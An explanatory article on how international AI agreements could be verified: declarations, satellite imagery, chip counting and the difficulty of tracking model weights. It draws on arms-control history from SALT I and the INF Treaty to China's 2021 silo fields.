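# What satellites and on-site inspectors can verify about AI: data centers, chips and model weights

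## What verification means and which AI assets are at issue

In international agreements, verification means gathering and assessing evidence of whether a party is complying. Governments have used it for decades in agreements on nuclear weapons, missiles and chemical weapons. More recently, researchers have asked whether it could work for artificial intelligence. A state that fears the risks of advanced AI may still refuse to limit its own work if it cannot tell whether a rival is also limiting its work.

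The AI systems at issue are large models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust step by step during training. Training a leading model takes many thousands of AI chips (processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100) running for weeks or months in a data center, a building that supplies them with electricity and cooling. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The assets involved range in size from data centers that draw as much power as a city to a file of trained weights that fits on a portable drive, and an outsider's chances of checking on them vary just as widely.

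### Rule, declaration, evidence, judgment

Suppose two states agree on a rule that neither will run a data center with more than 100,000 AI chips. Each then gives the other a declaration listing its data centers, with their addresses and chip counts. Satellite images, electricity records and inspectors' own chip counts supply evidence. Finally, a government or an international inspectorate has to judge whether the evidence fits the declaration, and whether any mismatch is a clerical error or a breach. Whoever makes this judgment can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a compliant site.

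Definitions in the AI literature differ mostly in how much verification is expected to achieve. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, include any process that lets states assess each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe tools that raise one party's confidence in another, usually by detecting violations. Confidence comes in degrees, so a method should be judged by how much confidence it adds and against what kind of cheating. Wasil and colleagues add that a warning should arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

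Refusal to cooperate is also evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cheating state may refuse to admit inspectors, and that the other parties could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can also make the refusal a breach. The paper warns that even a perfectly verified rule may be a bad one. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, and the model might still be dangerous.

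States accept verification because it makes possible deals that they would otherwise refuse. Harack and colleagues compare states without it to players in the prisoner's dilemma, who would both gain from cooperating but fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. They credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. But being open enough to prove compliance also exposes a state's secrets, and a government may think it loses more security by opening its data centers than it gains from the agreement.

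### Correct and complete

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a state lists twelve data centers holding 600,000 chips. Inspectors who visit all twelve and count 600,000 chips have confirmed that the declaration is correct, but they have learned almost nothing about whether a thirteenth data center exists. To confirm that the declaration is complete, someone has to search the state's whole territory, and perhaps other countries, for anything not on the list. The terms "correct" and "complete" come from nuclear safeguards, the system of checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs on civilian nuclear material.

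Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into the same two parts, correctness and completeness. To check correctness, a verifier has to establish that declared models and their outputs were produced as their owner claims and have the properties the rule requires. To check completeness, it has to establish that nobody is hiding data centers or large scattered collections of chips, and that all use of the known data centers is accounted for. Even if a data center is declared and all its chips are counted, some of those chips can still do undeclared work.

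Completeness is the harder half because it rests on not finding things, and a fruitless search is worth only as much as the search was good. The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the suspicion, before the search, that a hidden site exists, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Start at 20 percent. A search that would catch nine hidden sites in ten brings the figure down to about 2 percent; one that would catch three in ten leaves it at about 15. (The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a measured *d* for hidden AI data centers.)

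### Watching from outside and going in

National technical means are a state's own tools for monitoring another state without its permission. The phrase entered arms control in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to rely on such tools and promised not to interfere with each other's. The main one is remote sensing, which means observing a place from a distance, mostly by satellite, in visible light, infrared or radar. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, since a government can use all of these unilaterally. The main advantage of these methods is that they need no consent, but the party under observation can limit what they reveal, for example by putting a data center underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods can reveal the broad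 outline of a state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but are of limited use for learning what the chips compute.

On-site inspection is a visit by agreed inspectors under rules set in advance about which rooms they may enter, how much notice they must give and what instruments they may bring. Wasil and colleagues envisage visits to data centers to gauge their size and check their hardware, to chip factories to establish how many chips they make, and to AI developers to interview staff, audit documents and possibly review code. Scher and Thiergart believe that a low-tech version could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips at each declared data center and installing cameras so that no declared chip leaves unnoticed. The cameras would help keep an unbroken record of the chips, which arms controllers call continuity of knowledge. All of these inspections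 need the host's consent, and hosts may see them as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Inspectors can count chips in a data center but cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a model. Wasil and colleagues expect that detecting a forbidden training run on a visit would probably require chips that log their own activity.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful satellites are for verification. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means a valuable starting point and put remote sensing first among them. Baker and colleagues include satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements to their six main layers of verification, which are security features on the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews of staff, and national intelligence work. They differ mostly because they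 want to detect different things. Wasil and colleagues want to find forbidden facilities as well as forbidden training, whereas Baker and colleagues mainly want to know which models, data and code a state has used, which satellite images cannot show. However, many of the devices Baker and colleagues prefer do not yet exist or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

### The assets, from campus to file

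The sizes below are orders of magnitude. The counts are looser still, since companies and governments publish no full inventories.

| Asset | What it is | Rough size | How many exist | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt campus | A group of data center buildings with its own substations and cooling plant, drawing about what a large nuclear reactor produces | A square kilometre or more | A handful at or near this power, more under construction | No; a second one takes a year or more to build |
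| Smaller data center | One building, or part of one, with AI chips beside or instead of ordinary servers | From an office floor to a large warehouse | Thousands of data centers of all kinds; an uncertain share hold many AI chips | No, but an owner can convert an existing building |
| Chip factory | A plant that forms circuits on silicon wafers | Several football pitches | A few dozen at most for advanced chips | No; a new one takes years and machines from very few suppliers |
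| Server rack | A cabinet of servers with wiring and cooling | A large wardrobe, often weighing a tonne or more | Hundreds of thousands | No, but a truck can move it |
| AI chip | The processor that does the arithmetic | About a hand's breadth, with its mounting | Many millions | Only in a chip factory; one person can carry several |
| Weights file | The numbers that make up a trained model | Up to a few terabytes, on a portable drive | As many as the holders care to make | Yes, exactly, within minutes or hours |
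| Code and know-how | Training programs, and the methods researchers carry in their heads | Code takes up less room than the weights; know-how takes up none | Thousands of people hold parts of it | Code exactly; know-how by teaching or hiring |

The largest difference in the table is between the chip and the weights file. A chip that inspectors have counted in one building is not also running in another, but removing one copy of a weights file from its holder does not show how many others exist. This is why most proposals concentrate on hardware. Harack and colleagues observe that chips, being physical, are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, and that training or running any model requires computing hardware.

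Data centers are the easiest part of the hardware to see, but Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. They argue that many separate data centers may soon be able to work together as one, and that hidden data centers may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would restrict, and they come from a narrow supply chain that a few monitors could cover. Tracking them would require record-keeping on a very large scale, with a reliable count at the start and no gaps afterwards.

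Their worry about separate data centers working together affects which sites an agreement must cover. As long as large training runs are allowed, developers have good reason to do them in a few very large data centers. Under a ban, a violator would have reason to spread the work across smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart think that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that spreading the work this way will lose little efficiency. If they are right, an agreement has to include small data centers, because a careful violator would be least likely to use a gigawatt campus, the most conspicuous item in the table.

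### What different rules would require

Most of the evidence for checking a cap on data center size is physical, and some of it is outdoors, such as the extent of the buildings, the power lines and the cooling equipment. Inspectors can confirm a declared site by counting its chips, while finding undeclared sites means looking for large, hot structures that use a lot of power. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate measure of the energy reaching a site would give a rough estimate of its computing capacity, though perhaps only well enough to expose large violations. However, a state could get around the cap without breaking it by building ten data centers just under the limit and connecting them.

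A cap on training compute, such as a ban on any run above a fixed number of FLOP, closes that gap but is harder to verify, because the same chips in the same building could be training a forbidden model or answering ordinary users' questions. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips, then ruling out facilities that could not support a large run, and then checking the rest. Each remaining data center would keep a log of what its chips did, and the verifier would test the log, for instance by re-running samples of the work. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to add up to a violation. Scher and Thiergart judge this difficult overall, partly because re-running the work requires a computing site that both sides trust with their secrets.

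Parties might ban possession of a particular model because they agree it is too dangerous to keep or because one of them has stolen it. Inspectors can identify a file they are given by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but the ban concerns copies that nobody hands over. A copy on a drive on a shelf needs no chips and draws no power, so it falls outside the scheme of Baker and colleagues, which covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors can prove a breach by finding one copy, but they cannot prove compliance however many empty drives they check. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetry among the basic challenges of the field. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in prevention, through security strong enough to keep the weights from ever leaving one closely watched data center. A ban on running the model for millions of users would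 be easier to check than a ban on having it, because serving that many users takes many chips.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No agreement known to be in force between states requires checks of this kind on data centers, chips or models. The closest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue the United States and China announced in late September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither text sets any limits, so there is nothing yet to verify. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times'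 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, a week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign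 ministry spoke only of keeping the technology under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, and neither rules nor a method of checking them are public. Military AI would be a hard place to begin verification in any case. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more so after five years of serious effort, but they expect the same five years to make rules on data center computing verifiable.

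UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that US lawmakers are negotiating over whether this year's defence bill should require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, a measure that would not need China's agreement. Such tracking would give Washington some information about where American chips go, but none about the chips that China makes for itself.

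## What satellites detect of large and small weapons

The first agreements to limit nuclear missiles relied almost entirely on satellites for verification. The fifty years since have produced a long record of what satellites find and miss, and optics explains much of that record.

### How sharp an image from orbit can be

Light from a single point spreads out slightly when it passes through a telescope, so even a flawless instrument records the point as a small disc. Two points on the ground merge into one if their discs overlap too much. The smallest distance at which they stay separate is roughly

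*d* ≈ 1.22 × *λ* × *h* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *h* the satellite's altitude and *D* the aperture, which is the width of the telescope's opening. Physicists call this the diffraction limit. A wider mirror or a lower orbit sharpens the image, and a longer wavelength blurs it.

WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite, has an aperture of 1.1 m and orbits at 617 km, according to Apollo Mapping, a satellite image reseller. Green light has a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so the diffraction limit is 1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 617,000 m / 1.1 m, or about 0.38 m. The European Space Agency's *WorldView-3* page gives a ground sample distance (the width of one pixel on the ground) of 0.31 m. A pixel can be narrower than the limit because engineers can spread a blurred disc across several pixels. The satellite's sharpest band runs from 0.45 to 0.80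 micrometres, according to European Space Imaging's *WorldView-3*, and the limit rises from 0.31 m to 0.55 m over that range.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, not reflected sunlight. At everyday temperatures this radiation is strongest around 10 micrometres. Thermal cameras work either near that wavelength (long-wave infrared) or at 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave infrared). A thermal camera behind WorldView-3's telescope could at best resolve details of 2.7 m at 4 micrometres and 6.8 m at 10. The satellite would need a mirror 8 m across, wider than the James Webb Space Telescope's, to produce images as sharp at 4 micrometres as it does in green light.

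Diffraction limits the smallest detail a camera can resolve, and real cameras often fall short of that limit. WorldView-3 also carries a short-wave infrared camera, which records reflected sunlight rather than heat. Each of its pixels covers a patch of ground 3.7 m wide, according to DigitalGlobe's *WorldView-3*, though the diffraction formula would allow about 1.4 m at a wavelength of 2 micrometres.

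HotSat-2 has the sharpest thermal camera on the commercial market, with a resolution of 3.5 m. The British company SatVu launched it in March 2026 and began selling its images on June 29 (SatNews, 2026). The satellite works day and night and can film for up to a minute. Its predecessor lasted only six months in orbit, until December 2023. Another British company, SuperSharp, planned to launch a long-wave camera with a resolution of 3 m in 2026 (Reim, *SuperSharp To Launch Microsat With Unfoldable Infrared Camera In 2026*). The camera unfolds, which is one way to fit a wide aperture into a small satellite.

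Heat can show whether a site is running. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project in which analysts and students compared thermal with ordinary images and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. But the infrared a surface gives off depends on its material as well as its warmth, and bare metal radiates weakly, so a thermal image doesn't directly show temperature. eoPortal's satellite catalogue entry *HotSat / SatVu* includes a test image, taken from an aircraft over the docks at Birkenhead, in which some buildings look dark, probably because they have metal roofs.

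Governments keep the abilities of their reconnaissance satellites secret, but the formula gives a rough idea of their resolution. A mirror as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's (2.4 m), at an altitude of 300 km, would resolve about 8 cm in green light.

### Detecting, recognizing, identifying

Image analysts distinguish between detecting an object (something is there), recognizing it (it is a truck and not a bus) and identifying it (it is a particular model of missile launcher). In 1958 John Johnson, a researcher at a US Army laboratory, measured how much detail observers needed to do each of these with scale models of military targets. His results translate to about 2 pixels across the object's narrower side for detection, 8 for recognition and 13 for identification, each with an even chance of success. The table applies these thresholds to objects discussed later in this section, using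 approximate sizes.

| Object | Narrower side | Pixels across at 0.31 m (WorldView-3) | Pixels across at 3 m (daily wide-area images) | Pixels across at 3.5 m (thermal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor building at al-Kibar, Syria | 47 m | 152 | 16 | 13 |
| Construction shelter over a Chinese silo | 32 m | 103 | 11 | 9 |
| Shaft of a missile silo | 6 m | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Missile launch truck | 3 m | 10 | 1 | 1 |
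| Cruise missile | 0.5 m | 2 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Johnson's thresholds are rough guides. A very hot object can brighten a pixel much larger than itself, so a thermal camera may detect an engine that analysts could never recognize from the image. Analysts also use an object's surroundings, because a concrete box with a rail spur and a double fence suggests something different from the same box on a farm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what is visible at a typical industrial plant in images with pixels under a metre: the extent of the site, its buildings, fences and entrances, roads, vehicles, and any digging or construction.

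All this assumes that somebody is looking at the right place. WorldView-3 can photograph up to 680,000 square kilometres a day. Stanford HAI estimates that a human analyst can review about 100 square kilometres a day, so reviewing one satellite's full daily output could take about 6,800 analysts. In 2024 software could identify ships, aircraft and railcars by itself but could not determine whether a site was making weapons. It has probably improved since.

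### Timing, cloud, roofs and radar

The WorldView-3 satellite can photograph a site again within a day if the customer accepts an angled view with 1 m pixels. For a view within 20 degrees of vertical, the average wait is 4.5 days. The satellite always crosses the equator at 10:30 a.m. local time on the daylit side of its orbit, so anyone who knows the timetable can keep things indoors when it passes. Clouds and roofs block both visible light and infrared, although heat from inside a building may warm the roof or escape through vents.

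Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Microwaves have such long wavelengths that an ordinary antenna alone would produce a uselessly blurred image. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a 3 m antenna at an altitude of 500 km could not distinguish objects less than 6 km apart. The satellites therefore use synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes collected along several kilometres of a satellite's path to produce an image as sharp as an antenna that long would.

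Radar can also pass through fabric. In July 2021 the company Capella Space made a radar image of an inflatable dome at a suspected silo site in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* reports that analysts could make out the outlines of some structures inside but little detail, apart from the frame of the dome's airlock. A metal roof would have blocked the radar pulses.

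### Why movement matters

Suppose a satellite passes once a day and has a 30 percent chance of a clear sky each time. A silo stays where it is, so the chance of at least one clear image within ten days is 97 percent. Now suppose a truck leaves its garage once a month, for two hours, at a random time. The pass falls within those two hours one time in twelve, and the sky is clear on fewer than a third of those occasions, so the chance of photographing any one trip is 2.5 percent. Over a year of monthly trips it reaches about 26 percent. (These numbers are illustrative, and they favour the satellite, since the driver can choose a cloudy night.)

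SatVu plans a fleet of ten or more satellites, which could observe an important site up to 20 times a day. At that rate, hardly any two-hour trip would fall between passes. But the truck would be narrower than one pixel, and the fleet could observe only selected targets that often. To follow a truck from place to place, an analyst also has to know that the vehicle in today's image is the same one as in yesterday's.

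Even a sharp satellite image taken at the right moment does not show whether the canister on a launch truck holds a missile, a training dummy or nothing.

### SALT I and the choice of what to count

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. One restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that intensive research had gone into verifying the agreements without access to the other side's territory. This shaped what the Interim Agreement covered. It froze land-based launchers, most of them silos, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count while the submarines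 were in the shipyard or in port.

The agreement did not limit warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that this left both sides free to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The United States later completed a force of 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. Satellites could count the 550 silos, but Soviet planners had to account for 1,650 warheads. The agreement also did not limit missiles in storage, which satellites could not detect inside warehouses. It did not cover mobile land-based missiles either, though Washington declared that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

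Negotiators had limited an earlier treaty to what their instruments could detect. An essay in War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

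Roofs were already a problem for satellite monitoring under SALT I. Both sides promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede each other's satellites. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, states that this did not require changes in current construction practices. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union complained about the prefabricated shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during upgrades. The United States said the shelters kept off the weather, and in 1977 it cut their size by about half.

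It was also sometimes unclear what counted as a silo. In 1973, after the freeze had begun, satellites quickly revealed that the Soviet Union was digging new shafts at its missile bases. The United States took about four years to settle what they were for. Moscow said that they would hold launch control centres. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists these "special-purpose silos" among alleged Soviet violations, but the US government dropped the matter in 1977 because it had concluded that the shafts did serve as control centres.

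### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction in Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the other SALT I agreement, allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide defending missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across about 4,000 km of Soviet land.

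The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. No image could disprove this, since the same antenna can do that or give early warning of missiles. American officials argued that it was an early-warning radar, citing its position, orientation and likeness to known Soviet ones. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of US congressmen walk through the unfinished buildings and take photographs. Two years later Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down.

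Satellites did well here partly because the treaty restricted where an early-warning radar could stand and which way it could face, and a photograph shows both. If the drafters had instead banned radars intended for missile defence, the two sides would have been left arguing about intentions. The dispute still lasted six years because one of the treaty's exceptions depended on a radar's purpose.

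### Trucks and cruise missiles

By the time of the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the Soviet Union had put many of its newer missiles on trucks. American analysts could still count the garages at the missiles' home bases, but not see inside them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States request a display up to six times a year at bases for the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile. Within six hours, Soviet crews had to slide open the garage roofs and park the launchers outside, where satellites could see them. The INF and New START treaties also allowed inspectors to visit the bases.

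Mobile missile launchers are hard to find in a war, when their owner is hiding them. In early 1991 Iraq fired nearly 90 modified Scud missiles from trucks, most of them at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Crews hid the trucks under bridges and in culverts and drove off within minutes of a launch. American early-warning satellites detected the heat of the launches, and coalition aircraft patrolled the launch areas. Aircrews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases. They reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers during the war. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the US Air Force's own review, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Some of the targets had been decoys, and others had been ordinary trucks.

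Launch trucks are harder to find in wartime than under an arms agreement, because the owner is trying to hide them and the searcher has minutes rather than months. In peacetime, the trucks also have home bases, crews and maintenance halls. Still, the United States had complete control of the air over a desert with little cloud, and it failed to find trucks the size of a large lorry.

Cruise missiles on ships were even harder to verify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to limit nuclear-armed ones. The American Tomahawk was about 6 m long and half a metre wide, and its nuclear and conventional versions looked alike from outside. Crews stored it in canisters and fired it from the same tubes as other weapons. Satellites could count ships, and sometimes tubes, but not nuclear missiles. Inspectors with radiation detectors might have been able to count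 them. In July 1989 American scientists held a detector against a launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, in the Black Sea, and picked up the warhead inside. But the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships, and its policy was never to confirm or deny that a given ship carried nuclear weapons. When the two sides signed START in 1991, they left the missiles out. In separate political statements, each promised to deploy no more than 880 and to declare its numbers every year, but there was no means of checking.

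### Al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building that housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images well before then but could not tell what it was. The builders had added outer walls and a false roof, which hid a shape that might have reminded analysts of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. The site had no cooling tower, because buried pipes were to carry water from the river and back, and it had no obvious defences.

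In the spring of 2007, Israeli officials gave the U.S. government photographs taken on the ground and inside the building during construction. They showed the reactor's steel liner and, on top of the reactor, a grid of openings for fuel and control rods like the one at Yongbyon. The photographs allowed analysts to make sense of features in older satellite images, including a pumping station on the river bank that had no evident farm or town to serve.

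Syria cleared the wreckage within weeks and put up a new building on the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded only in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. US intelligence had low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons program, because it had not found the plant that would have extracted plutonium from the fuel.

In the table above, al-Kibar has more than enough pixels for identification in every column, but those pixels showed only its roof. The building was large and fixed and stood in open desert for years, so satellites detected it easily, but identifying it still took an inside source.

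### The silo fields of 2021

On 30 June 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that two researchers had found a field of missile silos under construction near Yumen, in China's Gansu province. Decker Eveleth had spotted them in commercial satellite images, building on earlier work with Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute. In a blog post that followed, *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 sites, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbour, across some 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres).

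Eveleth used images from the company Planet, whose small satellites photograph wide areas almost daily with pixels of 3 m. The sharpest satellites would not have been enough, because each of their images covers only about 30 square miles. The field would fill more than 20 such images, and nobody had a reason to order them. In Planet's images a silo shaft is only two pixels wide, but the inflatable domes that Chinese crews put up over the digging each cover more than 4,000 square metres. The domes hid the work from above, but they also led the researchers to the field. Analysts already knew such domes from a missile training area at Jilantai, where parts of a silo had lain in the open beside one.

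Other finds followed within weeks. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists noticed a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, where crews had put up at least 14 dome shelters. The grid of cleared ground suggested the field would eventually have about 110 silos, according to the federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. In August a US Air Force research institute reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia, as described in the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. By late 2021 the federation counted about 300 apparent silos across the fields. Crews had by then removed the shelters from more than 40, revealing silo hatches. Sharper images had shown that some other sites with similar spacing were wind turbines.

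Work at Yumen had begun in March 2020, some 15 months before the announcement. Lewis and Eveleth first thought it had started in 2021, but then found in older images that they had overlooked the earliest sites. Governments with better satellites may have known sooner. If not, one of the largest construction projects in the history of nuclear weapons was visible in images that anyone could buy and went unnoticed for over a year.

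The number of silos did not show how many missiles China planned to put in them. Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) warned that there could be far fewer missiles than silos, and that China had used decoy silos before. Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China was building more silos than missiles so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them, while Eveleth was neutral. The United States had a similar plan in the late 1970s, to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. In December 2025 the US Defense Department estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new fields, filling roughly a third of the silos.

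### Distinguishable and integrated

Size and movement account for much of this record but not all of it, since al-Kibar was large and stood still. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, offer an explanation based on two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the object looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. A verifier needs to look more closely when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes a close look dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector who comes to see one thing will also see many others.

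| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | States rely on satellites or tightly limited inspections. Examples: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States accept intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | States reject most forms of verification, and agreements fail. Examples: cyber weapons, space weapons after 1970 |

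Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 weapon technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This tally is less persuasive than their archival evidence, because they decided both how to classify each technology and where each period began and ended.

Vaynman and Volpe's best case is the long-range missile. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and demanded inspections of Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for both. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos at remote bases, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American analysts could now tell them apart easily, and the United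 States dropped its demand for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites had little to do with the change in the American position, though other scholars credit them with making SALT I possible. The two explanations are compatible. Analysts needed photographs to tell silos from launch pads, but better photographs would have helped little while missiles and space rockets shared pads.

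Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful satellites over time. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification provisions. But by the 1970s, both superpowers were developing spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it, and such craft could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle among the banned weapons.

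The other cases in this section fit the theory less well. Vaynman and Volpe classify cruise missiles as easy to distinguish, which is true when they are compared with civilian technology. But the dispute in the START talks was over telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, both of them military, and the theory has no variable for that. Nor does it have one for the warheads that SALT I left uncounted. In the Scud search, pilots could have told a launcher from a lorry at close range, but they could not find the launchers. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish and little integrated, so the theory correctly predicts that states would accept inspections of declared reactors. Syria, however, disguised al-Kibar as a building of no interest rather than as a civilian reactor, and did not tell the IAEA about it.

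In all these cases, the object was small, mobile or under cover. Vaynman and Volpe partly allow for this. They list size among the things that make a technology distinguishable, but they also say that aircraft, armoured vehicles and cruise missiles often needed inspections because they were small or mobile, a reason unrelated to civilian use. Treating visibility as a separate variable would be clearer. Satellites alone were enough when the object was both visible and distinguishable, as a silo is.

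Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to fail, because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be widespread. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, which means states would react to a violation only after the harm is done. Their prediction is about AI software. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data and did not consider data centers. The essay in War on the Rocks applies their variables to large clusters of AI chips and places these somewhere between silos and biotechnology. A cluster is fairly visible, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking one training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

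## How on-site inspectors count declared items

SALT I left out warheads and stored missiles because satellites could not count them. Later treaties limited such items, and governments verified the limits by sending inspectors into the buildings to check whether the host country's list was correct.

The INF Treaty was the first large trial of this method. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, about 2,700 of them. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the US inspection agency, records that American and Soviet inspectors counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other declared items in the 60 days from July 1, 1988. American teams went to 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

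### One inspection, step by step

First, each government told the other how many treaty items it had, where they were, and the length, width, height and weight of each type. Inspectors would identify missiles with tape measures, so both sides wanted reference figures they could trust. An American team went to six Soviet sites, picked one missile and one launcher of each type at random, and measured them. A Soviet team measured the American missiles.

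For a short-notice inspection, a government then gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival, without naming the site. The team leader named it between 4 and 24 hours after landing. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, then allowed the host nine hours to get the team there.

Within an hour of being told which site would be inspected, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and their equipment from leaving it. No inspectors were there yet to enforce this freeze, so for up to eight hours it depended on the host's good faith and its fear of being seen by a passing satellite. The freeze ended after the inspectors had arrived and been given a briefing of no more than an hour. From then on, inspectors stood at the exits and searched any vehicle large enough to carry a treaty item before it could leave.

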